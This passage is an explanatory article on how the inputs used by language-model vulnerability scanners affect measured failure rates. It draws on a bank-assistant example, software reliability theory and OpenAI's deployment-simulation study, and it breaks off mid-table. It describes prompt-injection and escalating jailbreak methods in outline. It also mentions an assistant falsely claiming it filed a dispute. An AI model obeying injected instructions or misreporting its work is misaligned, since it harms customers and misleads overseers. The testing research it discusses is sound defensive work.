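# How samples of real use change what automated vulnerability testing of language models finds

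## What automated vulnerability testing does with its inputs

Automated vulnerability testing means sending many inputs to a language model, or to an application built on one, and using software to flag the replies that fail. It grew out of red teaming, the security practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The programs that do this testing are called scanners. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's Garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted.

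Many of the inputs that scanners send are generic probes, which are written without reference to how people use the particular system. Prompts from a public attack collection are one example. The alternative is a usage sample, a set of inputs drawn from what people send to the system or to a similar one. The obvious source is production traffic, the conversations that a released system has with its users. A usage sample is a representative sample only if each kind of input appears in it about as often as it does in use. For example, a set of conversations saved because they went wrong is a usage sample but not a representative one.

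### A bank's assistant and the ways it can fail

Giskard, a company that publishes an open-source scanner, builds much of its documentation around a customer-support assistant for a retail bank, which is the running example here. In Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities*, customers can ask the assistant about their accounts, cards, payments and disputed charges, but it may not give investment advice or reveal one customer's data to another. Giskard's *Run Garak and DeepTeam Scanners* includes a small working version for an invented Northgate Bank. It gives a general-purpose model a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, which contains both the rules and the customer records. The customer in the conversation is Ada Lovelace, but the prompt also includes Alan Turing's card and balance, and only a written instruction keeps the assistant from revealing them.

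Scanner makers use "vulnerability" for almost any fault in a reply that could hurt a customer, the bank or a third party. This is broader than the usual meaning in conventional computer security, which is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The faults include harmful content, such as instructions for a crime, and leaked data, such as Turing's balance. Giskard's *What the Scan Looks For* gives a bank example of prompt injection, in which the assistant obeys instructions hidden in material it processes. A customer pastes in a card statement to ask about one charge, and the statement contains an instruction to list the last transactions on a different account. False claims also count, such as telling customers they have 90 days to dispute a charge when the policy allows 60, or quoting a mortgage rate that appears in none of the bank's documents.

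The list should also include deception about work done. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that it has filed a dispute when it hasn't. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* mentions deceiving users and producing banned content as behaviors whose frequency safety tests try to estimate.

Several of these faults can occur without an attacker. A customer with 40,000 dollars in a checking account might honestly ask whether to move it into the bank's index fund, and a well-informed answer would still break the rule against investment advice. The dispute deadline also comes up in ordinary business. A test with only hostile prompts can miss such cases.

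### Produce inputs, run the system, grade the replies

Giskard's *LLM Vulnerabilities*, the guide to the company's older scanner, divides a test into three phases. The scanner produces inputs meant to bring out some unwanted behavior, runs the system on them and collects the outputs, then evaluates each output for that behavior. The model or rule that does this evaluation is called the grader. A rule might search the reply for phrases typical of a refusal. A grading model reads the whole exchange and applies a criterion written in plain words, such as whether the assistant gave investment advice.

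The usual result is a failure rate, the share of replies that show a given fault, often stated per 100,000 replies. Work on scanners calls it the attack success rate. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define it as

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i, M(x_i))}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of inputs, *x*ᵢ is one input, *M*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply to it, and the grader *g* returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not.

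The formula shows that the rate can depend on the grader and the inputs as well as the model. In 22 of the 25 Garak attack categories that Erez and colleagues examined, two graders disagreed on more than 5% of identical replies. A thousand questions about lost cards and a thousand jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its own rules) will probably give very different rates for the same assistant, and both rates can be correct.

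### What Giskard's current scan sends

Giskard has rewritten its scanner and now lists the new package as the successor to the version 2 scan. To test the bank's assistant, a user writes a sentence or two about what it does and what it must refuse. Seven generators then produce test cases. Some pass the description to a language model that writes new attacks, while others replay fixed collections.

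The broadest generator covers eight built-in categories, including stereotypes, illegal activities, politics and unauthorized advice. According to Giskard's *Generators*, a language model writes five rules per category by default, then writes a realistic prompt for each rule intended to make the assistant break it, for a total of 40 test cases. Two more generators run conversations of up to ten turns. One of them, Crescendo, starts with a harmless question and moves step by step toward a harmful goal. Its eight default goals include botulinum toxin, an explosive device and the claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

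The remaining four use fixed material. One replays a bundled set of prompt injections. Two replay public collections, do-not-answer and HarmBench. The last takes harmful prompts and appends strings of nonsense characters that an optimizer found to make models more likely to comply.

The description makes the scan more relevant to a bank, and Giskard advises users to name the assistant's boundaries in it so that attacks target those rules. But disclosure of customer records, perhaps the fault a bank fears most, is not one of the eight categories. The fixed collections are the same for every application, and Giskard's *How the Scan Works* warns that a pass on them "says nothing about your own rules."

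The default scan uses no customer messages. A language model generates even the tailored attacks from a short description, so they may lack the half-finished questions and pasted statements that customers send. If the user caps the total number of test cases, the scan divides them randomly among the generators, and some generators may get none. The report then shows no failures for those generators, just as it would if they had run and found none. Giskard calls the resulting pass rate a sample, not a measurement of risk.

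### Four uses of a usage sample

Suppose the bank exports 500 customer messages and hands them to a scanner. The scanner can do four quite different things with them.

Automated vulnerability testing can send its inputs to the model unchanged. OpenAI does this on a large scale with a method it calls deployment simulation. The company takes conversation prefixes, which are recorded conversations cut off after a user message, and has a new model write the next reply. The general name for this is replay. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* contrasts the method with the usual evaluations before release, which rely on synthetic, handwritten or production prompts chosen for their difficulty.

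Giskard's current scan allows a simpler kind of replay. *Scan With Your Own Dataset* describes a hypothetical bank whose staff save every message that got the assistant to misbehave: the statement with an instruction in a merchant's name, the savings question that drew investment advice, and the chat that ended in an unauthorized fee waiver. After six months, every prompt in the file has worked at least once against this assistant, so running the file after every change is a good way to catch old faults that return. But the file is a difficult-prompt set, meaning that its prompts were chosen because they made earlier models fail, so the share that the assistant fails today is a poor measure of how often customers run into trouble.

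A scanner can also alter messages before it sends them, as Giskard's older character-injection detector did. In the documented example, a customer asked a support chatbot whether the company had a mobile app, and the chatbot gave a sensible answer. The detector then added a long run of control characters, invisible codes such as the carriage return, to the end of the question and sent it again. The second answer was gibberish that included advice on removing a rotor arm from a centrifuge.

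According to Giskard's *Detectors for LLM models*, the detector by default tested at most 100 messages and added 1,000 repetitions of a control character to the end of each. It compared each new reply with the original using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, and reported a problem when more than 10% of the replies had changed significantly. This design is useful because the reply to the untouched message serves as a control, and an ordinary message could reveal the fault without anybody writing a hostile request. However, the resulting rate applies to messages that end in 1,000 control characters, which customers do not normally send.

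The third option is to show the sample to a generator as examples. KNIME, a data-analysis platform that offers Giskard's older scanner as a building block, lets users attach a table of common prompts. It says this can improve the detectors that rely on a language model, but gives no figures. The idea is reasonable, because a model that has seen how customers write about cards should produce more believable attacks. However, the generator writes new text, which does not keep the proportions of the original sample.

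Finally, the scanner can send a fixed collection of attacks without using the sample. Garak mostly replays published attacks, and when run through Giskard it does not use even the description of the application. Giskard's older prompt-injection detector loaded its prompts from a list in the company's own repository. In *How can we use internal or Giskard meta data mirror*, a user asked about substituting another source and was told that there was no way to override the list yet. A fixed collection is useful mainly for testing two systems on the same prompts, but it cannot show how either system handles its own customers.

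### Checking that the scanner used the sample

A user may not notice which of the four has happened. In GitHub issue 2205 in Giskard's repository, *Is it normal that the run method of Detectors doesn't use the given dataset*, rdion044 describes trying to run the older information-disclosure detector on prompts from a local file. The detector generated its own test cases instead. In the source code, rdion044 found that the scanner used the supplied dataset only to detect which languages it contained.

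This is one user's reading of the code, but Giskard's own reference for the detectors is consistent with it. According to the reference, the information-disclosure detector probes the model with inputs that the detector generates, and its settings have no option for adding the user's prompts. The detectors for harmful content, stereotypes and output formatting share the same base code, so the same is probably true of them. KNIME's advice to supply example prompts suggests otherwise, but it may refer to other detectors or another version.

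In Giskard's *LLM Quickstart*, the user builds a dataset of two climate questions and passes it to the scan along with the model. According to the tutorial, the dataset is for checking that the connection to the model works, though a user could easily assume that the scan tests the model on those questions. In *Using Giskard for scanning existing Q&A chat with LLM*, OrenRachmil wanted to scan with questions and answers saved from chats with a model instead of new prompts. The reply was that generating new adversarial prompts is precisely the goal of the scan.

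Giskard's *LLM scan* warned users of the older scanner that data in their dataset would go to the provider of the grading model. A bank could have shared its customers' messages with an outside company without getting any tests that used them.

Giskard's current scanner runs the user's own prompts, but not necessarily all of them. Unless the user sets a total, each fixed collection contributes at most 20 cases, chosen at random, so a bank that supplies 500 messages and keeps the default settings has only 20 of them tested. It is safest to compare the prompts the scanner sent with the original file and count how many were sent unchanged, altered or not at all. This is fairly easy because a user can generate the test cases and read them before running them.

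### How four scanners differed in 2024

Such differences show up in the results. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran Garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against the same four language models, with about 5,000 prompts in all. The versions they tested date from the second half of 2024, and Giskard has since replaced its own, so the comparison is useful as a historical record but not for choosing a scanner today.

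| Scanner | Main source of its prompts | Prompts | Reported jailbreak success against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | Fixed collections | 3,947 | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | Fixed tests, many built from insecure code | 1,008 | 49% |
| PyRIT | An attacking model, during the test | 330 | 9% |
| Giskard | Fixed collections and a model that reads a description | 190 | 8% |

All four figures in the last column describe one model and one broad type of attack. The scanners also give conflicting results about which models are safer. PyRIT's jailbreaks succeeded about equally often against GPT-4o (9%) and Cohere's Command-R (8%), while Giskard's succeeded 8% of the time against GPT-4o and 57% against Command-R.

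The scanners' results differed partly because of their prompts and partly because each scanner graded its own results. Brokman and colleagues labeled more than a thousand replies by hand and found errors in every grader. Garak's grader misjudged up to 37% of successful attacks. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it counted a reply as a refusal even though the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. PyRIT and Giskard, which used language models as graders, were the most reliable of the four scanners.

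### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of inputs in a test and the mix in real use. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for a tool that monitors such changes, defines input drift as a difference between the inputs' probability distribution *P*(**z**) and a reference distribution *P*ref(**z**). A statistical test assumes the two are equal and rejects that assumption if the *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance, falls below a chosen threshold.

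An example with invented numbers for the bank shows how a shift affects a failure rate. Suppose that of 100,000 customer messages, 95,000 are routine questions, 4,900 are savings questions that invite investment advice, and 100 contain pasted text with a hidden instruction. The assistant fails on 1 in 5,000 of the routine questions, 1 in 50 of the savings questions and 3 in 10 of the hidden instructions. In use, it will fail about 19 + 98 + 30 = 147 times per 100,000 messages, and two thirds of those failures will be investment advice.

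A test of the same assistant on 300 messages, 100 of each kind, would produce about 32 failures on average, a rate of nearly 11% and more than 70 times the rate in use. Thirty of the 32 would come from hidden instructions. A bank that relied on this test would focus on prompt injection and leave most of its actual failures unaddressed. Yet the assistant, the grader and the failure rate for each kind of message are the same in the test and in use.

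Real systems show the effect too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when OpenAI's researchers forecast whether particular faults would become more or less common with a new model, replayed conversations gave the right direction in 12 of 13 cases and difficult prompts in 7. Difficult prompts may still be better for a bank that wants to know whether a hidden instruction can ever extract another customer's balance. With only 100 messages in every 100,000 containing such an instruction, a representative sample of 500 would probably include none.

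## Decide what the test must establish

A bank might test its assistant to estimate how often a known fault, such as unauthorized investment advice, occurs in use. It might instead want to discover faults nobody at the bank has thought of, or to find out what a determined attacker can make the assistant do. Inputs that suit one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

Estimating how often a known fault occurs requires a representative sample, because the rate depends on both how often customers send each kind of message and how the assistant handles it.

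A test meant to discover unknown faults needs varied messages. Most of a representative sample would be about lost cards and account balances, which the assistant has probably dealt with thousands of times. It makes more sense to favor long messages, rare topics and the kinds of request that earlier models handled badly. Real messages are still useful, because customers send things that a tester wouldn't think of, but matching how often each kind occurs matters much less.

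Testers need to attack a system to find out what harm an attacker can cause. An attacker chooses what to send, reads the reply and tries again, so the share of attacks in last month's traffic is a poor guide to the danger. One successful attack could expose every customer record in the system prompt. A fixed collection of published attacks is a reasonable start, but a skilled person, or a program that adapts to each reply, comes closer to how a real attacker behaves.

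### Failure rates and the chance of seeing a failure

The overall failure rate θ (theta) is a sum over the kinds of input:

$$\theta = \sum_{k} p_k f_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of traffic that belongs to kind *k*, and *f*ₖ is the chance that the assistant's reply to such a message fails. If the bank draws *n* messages independently from its traffic, each has a chance of 1 − θ of passing, and all of them pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

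$$1 - (1 - \theta)^n$$

Suppose the bank has improved its assistant since the earlier example and now sorts its traffic a little differently. The numbers are again invented.

| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Chance of failure | Failures per 100,000 messages | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 39% |
| Messages with pasted documents | 4.9% | 1 in 500 | 9.8 | 40% |
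| Direct attacks | 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 5.0 | 21% |
| All messages | 100% | | 24.3 | 100% |

A thousand attack probes would produce about 50 failures, all of a type that accounts for only 21% of failures in real use. If the bank fixed them all, its customers would still encounter 19.3 failures per 100,000 messages.

A thousand messages drawn at random from the traffic would have only a 22% chance of showing any failure. But if the bank handles a million messages a month, it should expect about 243 failures a month. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same kind of projection, multiplying an estimated failure probability by the expected number of queries.

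The second formula also applies to an attacker who keeps trying, with θ as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If θ is 1 in 20 and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. A real attacker learns from each reply and may need fewer attempts.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers dealt with this problem long before language models. John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs in the 1970s, helped create the field of software reliability engineering. One of its main tools is the operational profile, a list of the kinds of input a system receives, with the probability of each. The bank's kinds of message and their shares of traffic are a very simple operational profile.

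In Musa's (1999) example of a call-forwarding service, answered voice calls to customers without a pager make up 18% of operations, and unanswered ones make up 17%. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa explains how testers use such percentages to allocate test cases. They had 500 test cases for the same service and gave 17% of them, or 85, to fax calls. Within each operation, they chose with equal probability among the possible variations, such as whether the service forwarded the call to a local number.

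If the bank divided 500 test cases this way, 475 would be ordinary questions, about 25 would be pasted documents and at most one would be a direct attack. That is too few attacks to test for a fault that could expose customer records. Under Musa's method, testers run critical operations more often than their share of use alone would justify. The raw share of failures then no longer matches the failure rate in real use, but testers can correct for this by weighting the results.

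Musa reports large benefits from operational profiles. Between two releases of an AT&T telephone switching system, customer-reported problems fell by a factor of ten, system testing time halved and total development time fell by 30%. Musa taught courses on the method, however, and other things may have changed between the releases. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a large company could use operational profiles in practice, but weaker evidence that they caused the whole improvement.

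### Random tests and partitions

An operational profile is most useful if tests that imitate use also find faults well, and many engineers doubted that they did. The usual advice was to use partition testing, which means dividing the possible inputs into classes and testing at least one input from each. The classes might correspond to features in the specification or to paths through the code. Random testing ignores the classes and draws from all the inputs, and most engineers considered it the worst method.

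Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random testing with partition testing by simulation. They created programs with 25 or 50 classes of input and gave each class a 2% chance of failing almost always and a 98% chance of failing less than 4.9% of the time. Partition testing used one input from each class, and random testing used the same number of inputs overall. The two methods were about equally likely to find a failure. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing could be the better choice if it saved the work of defining classes.

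Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, were so surprised by this result that they varied the assumptions to see whether it still held. Partition testing always came out ahead, but random testing remained at least 80% as effective, except when they assumed that the classes most likely to fail were also the ones people used least, as with direct attacks on the bank's assistant. Random testing was then as little as 77% as effective.

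They concluded that partitions help mainly when the tester already has a good idea of where the failures are. They proposed "suspicion testing," which concentrates on parts of a program that have failed before, that developers changed late, or that the least experienced programmer wrote. The bank could likewise concentrate tests on a recently revised fee policy or a new tool for filing disputes.

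Hamlet and Taylor also distinguished looking for failures from gaining confidence that few remain. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester must run about 4.6 million tests drawn from real use without a failure. Passing one test in each of 100 classes of input gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. Choosing the classes cleverly does not make up for having so few tests.

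The file of past failures at Giskard's hypothetical bank has a related problem. According to Hamlet and Taylor, once developers have fixed the faults that a set of tests targets, passing those tests has little further significance. A perfect score on the file is therefore weak evidence about any other fault. But they considered partition testing the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that users discover them too late.

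Later work complicated the comparison. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014) models a systematic method that tests one input from each class but requires analysis before every test. As that analysis takes longer, the method needs more time to find the same number of errors, and random testing can become faster. *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) describes a shift toward a compromise that gives each class tests in proportion to its size, much like stratified sampling in a survey.

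### The reliability a test delivers

Most of these comparisons scored a method by its chance of finding at least one failure. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) argued that this is the wrong score because some failures are far more common in use than others. They asked instead how often a program would still fail after its developers had fixed everything the test exposed. They distinguished debug testing, in which testers look for failures, from operational testing, in which testers draw inputs with the same probabilities as in use and wait for failures to appear.

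Their model divides a program's failing inputs into failure regions, each of which a single fix would repair. Region *i* has a failure rate *q*ᵢ, the chance that an input in use falls in it, and a detection rate *d*ᵢ, the chance that a debug test does. If every debug test draws from the same mix of inputs, the expected failure rate after *T* tests and the resulting fixes is

$$\sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T \ \text{(debug testing)} \qquad \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T \ \text{(operational testing)}$$

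A region contributes its full failure rate unless the tests hit it, in which case it contributes nothing. Debug testing does badly when its detection rates are high for regions that hardly matter in use. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme case the "debugger's nightmare," in which testers keep finding and fixing faults but the program barely becomes more reliable.

In one of their examples, a program has one large failure region that causes a failure once in 100 uses and five small ones that each cause a failure once in 1,000. The goal is to reduce the program's failure rate from 1.5% to 1%, which requires fixing either the large region or all five small ones. Six operational tests have a 9% chance of finding any failure and a 6% chance of reaching the goal. A debug tester runs one test aimed at each region, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large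 one. These six tests have a 97% chance of finding a failure but only a 4% chance of reaching the goal.

Frankl and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, and they also give cases that favor debug testing. Debug testing does better when the tester has good instincts about which failures are common. It is the only realistic way to find failures that are extremely rare in use, though it cannot then demonstrate how reliable the program has become. Their measure reflects how often failures occur but not how much harm each one does, so using it alone would undervalue a test for leaked customer records.

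In the bank example, whether attack probes or random messages work better depends on the number of tests. Suppose a single fix would repair all the failures of one kind. A thousand attack probes would almost certainly expose the attack failures, and fixing them would leave 19.3 failures per 100,000 messages. A thousand random messages would leave 22.3 on average, because they would usually find nothing to fix. Random messages would match the attack probes at about 2,700 tests, and after 20,000 they would leave 4.6.

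Splitting the thousand tests would do better than either. A hundred attack probes have a 99% chance of exposing the attack fault, so the bank could use the other 900 tests on messages with pasted documents. This split would leave about 11.1 failures per 100,000 on average. But to work this out, the bank would need to know each kind of message's share of traffic and, at least roughly, how often each kind fails.

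### What carries over to language models

Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a model's reliability depends on which group of users it serves. Two people can see very different failure rates from the same model because they ask for different things.

Zhao also uses an old study of nine large IBM software products to show why counting faults can mislead. About a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once every 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of them would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A scanner report that lists a hundred successful jailbreaks misleads in the same way if its readers treat the number as a measure of how often customers will run into trouble.

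The definition of reliability carries over too. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) define it as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile. If the failure rate θ is known, this probability is the (1 − θ)ⁿ given earlier, so the bank's assistant has a 78% chance of handling 1,000 messages without a failure.

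That calculation assumes that tasks are independent, which is reasonable when each one starts in a new chat. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that this assumption fails in long conversations and in agents, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If the assistant misreads a disputed charge in its second reply, its next five replies may also be wrong, and counting all six as independent failures would be misleading.

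Frankl and colleagues' model also assumes that a given input always fails or always succeeds, but a language model can answer the same question correctly nine times and incorrectly the tenth. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* instead treats failure as a probability for each reply. It also finds that the ratios between models' failure rates depend on whether failure includes only harmful replies or also failures to refuse and gibberish.

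Fixes are also harder to reason about. A programmer can often correct one line of code and leave the rest alone, but when the bank rewrites its system prompt or the provider retrains the model, the change can affect replies unrelated to the fault. Frankl and colleagues acknowledged that it was optimistic to assume fixes never create new failures in ordinary software, and the assumption is probably less realistic for language models. Zhao adds that rewording a request without changing the task can change how a model behaves, so the bank shouldn't assume that its system will handle all questions about disputed charges the way it handles one of them.

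Another difficulty is that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). The paper proposes estimating how likely each test query is to produce a given behavior, then projecting how the highest of these probabilities will grow with more queries. For example, it uses 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the particular test set, so testers still need to choose inputs carefully.

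The operational profile is least useful against attackers. Zhao treats security as a separate question from reliability, as do Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who note that security normally requires a threat model, a description of who might attack and what they could do. If the bank blocks one kind of attack, the attackers will probably switch to another, so the bank's own fixes can make last month's proportions wrong.

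### Red teams seldom draw on user research

All of this assumes that the people who design the tests know something about the system's users. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Few of them drew on user research to decide which harms to look for, and some tried to imagine the user's point of view instead. When asked whom they were trying to protect, interviewees gave vague answers, such as teenagers or people who easily believe others.

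Some teams tested models using lists of terms. At a social media company, four team members each checked a different set of keywords for a system that writes comments, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list. An outside expert on a government project received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. Testers can use such a list to check whether a model produces banned words, but not to learn what people ask the system or how often.

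There were exceptions. One company recruited particularly aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers. A participant described a survey that found older people were unlikely to trust an AI system again after it gave them false information. A team working on a psychological therapy system learned that its users were impatient with long assessments, even though psychologists had advised on the design. A tester working from a list of attacks would have trouble guessing these facts about how people behave with a system.

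The study can't show how common the problem is, because it had only 17 participants, recruited through social networks and referrals. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and several were university researchers with no product of their own to test. But Ren and colleagues' explanation is plausible elsewhere too. They suggest that red teaming often begins only after developers have built the product, when there is little time to study users and changes are expensive.

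Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams from the early design stage and studying malicious users as well as vulnerable ones. The company may already have some of the information this requires. Musa found that software teams were often unaware of how much usage data their companies had, because the business side usually held it. At a bank, the staff who handle complaints and disputed charges would be good people to ask first.

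## How findings differ between ordinary traffic and difficult prompts

Few testers can run ordinary messages and difficult prompts on the same system and then see which better predicted its failures in use. OpenAI can, because it runs ChatGPT and keeps many of the conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts from replayed conversations with forecasts from Challenging Prompts, the company's difficult-prompt set, and checks both against what happened after release. Replay did better than the difficult prompts, but much of its lead came from a few categories. Overall, replay was no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change.

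### Twenty faults in 1.3 million conversations

The study covers the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. OpenAI's researchers used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 with each of the three earlier models, going back to August 2025. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. An automatic process first removed account identifiers and other identifying details.

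The researchers left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees and enterprise customers. They also left out OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the API, which other companies use to connect their software to the models. A bank's assistant built on GPT-5.4 would normally use the API, so the sample contains no conversations of that kind.

For the replay, the researchers picked user messages at random and had the new model write one reply to each. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply for 20 faults. After release, the researchers applied the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model. An overly strict grader would inflate both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so a close match between them doesn't prove that either is right.

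Eleven of the faults are kinds of content that OpenAI does not allow:

- harassment, hate and extremism
- graphic violence
- help with violent wrongdoing, and help with non-violent wrongdoing
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- unsafe replies about self-harm
- replies that reinforce delusional or manic beliefs
- replies that encourage emotional dependence on the model

The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

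### Three forecasts for each fault

The replay forecast is the share of replayed replies that show the fault. To forecast GPT-5.4's faults, the researchers had it answer conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts is a test set drawn from production traffic. OpenAI introduced it when older tests had become too easy to show further progress. It uses the results in launch decisions and publishes them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the error rates on the set do not represent average production traffic.

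It is easy to see from these prompts whether a new model does better or worse than the last one, but harder to turn the score into a failure rate. For each category, the researchers fitted a line through the results of three earlier models:

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

Here *x* is the share of difficult prompts that a model failed, *q* is its failure rate in production, and α and β are the slope and intercept of the line. The researchers then put GPT-5.4's score into the formula. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this forecast might be poor even if the prompts were informative.

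The difficult prompts cover only nine of the 20 faults. To have a comparison for all 20, the researchers also used the previous model's rates, assuming each fault would stay exactly as common. Where a zero count would have caused problems with logarithms or ratios, they replaced the observed rate *K*/*N* with (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1).

The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 in the nine categories with difficult prompts. All figures except the percentages are rates per 100,000 replies.

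| Category | Difficult prompts failed | Forecast from difficult prompts | Forecast from replay | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
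| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Difficult prompts are a poor guide to which failures a safety team should prioritize in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed difficult prompts about graphic violence two and a half times as often as those about sexual content, but in production, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as graphic violence. The model passed every difficult prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, yet in production it helped with such wrongdoing in about 11 of every 100,000 replies.

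### Predicting whether a fault will become more common

Nine categories and three changes of model give 27 comparisons. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 16. The better-known result, 12 of 13 for replay and 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts, covers only the comparisons in which the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the other 14 comparisons, the difficult prompts were right nine times and replay eight times.

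Someone who has only the forecasts should probably expect accuracy closer to 20 in 27 than to 12 in 13, because nobody knows before release which faults will change by a factor of 1.5. It is still reasonable to care most about large changes. Self-harm failures, for example, went from 5.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 5.5 with GPT-5.1, so it hardly matters that both methods wrongly predicted a rise.

Among the large changes, replay was right and the difficult prompts were wrong in five cases, three about extremism and two about violent wrongdoing. The reverse never occurred. Excluding extremism, replay was right in 17 of 24 comparisons and the difficult prompts in 16.

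GPT-5.4 was also the only model for which the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Each method got seven of nine forecasts right for that release. Replay was right about all four large changes, while the difficult prompts were right about two of them but did better on the small changes.

Replay and the difficult prompts were sometimes both wrong. Disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1 to 88.7 with GPT-5.2, although both methods had indicated that it would fall.

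### Extremism

For extremism, the grader looked for praise, propaganda, recruitment or assistance for extremist causes. The production rate per 100,000 was 0.1 with GPT-5, 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. None of the four models failed any of the difficult prompts, so every comparison between them was a tie. The researchers counted each tie as a wrong answer, which seems fair, since the results on difficult prompts did not predict the more than fivefold rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

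The rate forecast was no more useful. When a model has no failures, its adjusted score is 0.5 / (n + 1), where n is the number of prompts the researchers ran, so the score depends only on n. From this score, the formula forecast a rate of 0.1 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

The set of extremism prompts may be too small. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports extremism scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.5 and 96.2%, 98.1% and 98.1% for the three GPT-5.6 models. Four, two, one and one failures in a set of 53 prompts would produce exactly those scores. If the set was the same size for the earlier models, a model with a perfect score could still fail as many as one such prompt in 18, at 95% confidence.

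Replay predicted the right direction in all three comparisons, but by small margins. Its rates were 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 for GPT-5.4, about what one and two flagged replies would give in 200,000 replayed conversations. The other two comparisons also seem to depend on a difference of about one reply. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so chance may explain three of the five cases that make up replay's lead on large changes. Replay's forecast of the rate was much closer than the forecast from the difficult prompts, though still too low by a factor of 3.5.

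### Predicting the rate itself

Across 60 combinations of fault and release, replay's forecasts correlated with the production rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's shorter account of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The correlation is weaker evidence for replay than it seems, because some faults are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 when replay is the predictor and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

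The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat the old rates, meaning that they put it on public record before they saw the results. The data did not support it. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 in a one-sided test). They scored each forecast *p* by

$$-\left[\hat{\theta}\ln p + (1-\hat{\theta})\ln(1-p)\right]$$

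where $\hat{\theta}$ is the rate observed after release and a lower score is better. If two forecasts are wrong by the same factor, the one for the more common fault adds more to the average, in proportion to how common it is. A few common faults can therefore decide the result.

The nine faults that are not kinds of disallowed content show how this happened. The figures are again rates per 100,000 replies.

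| Fault | Forecast from replay | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
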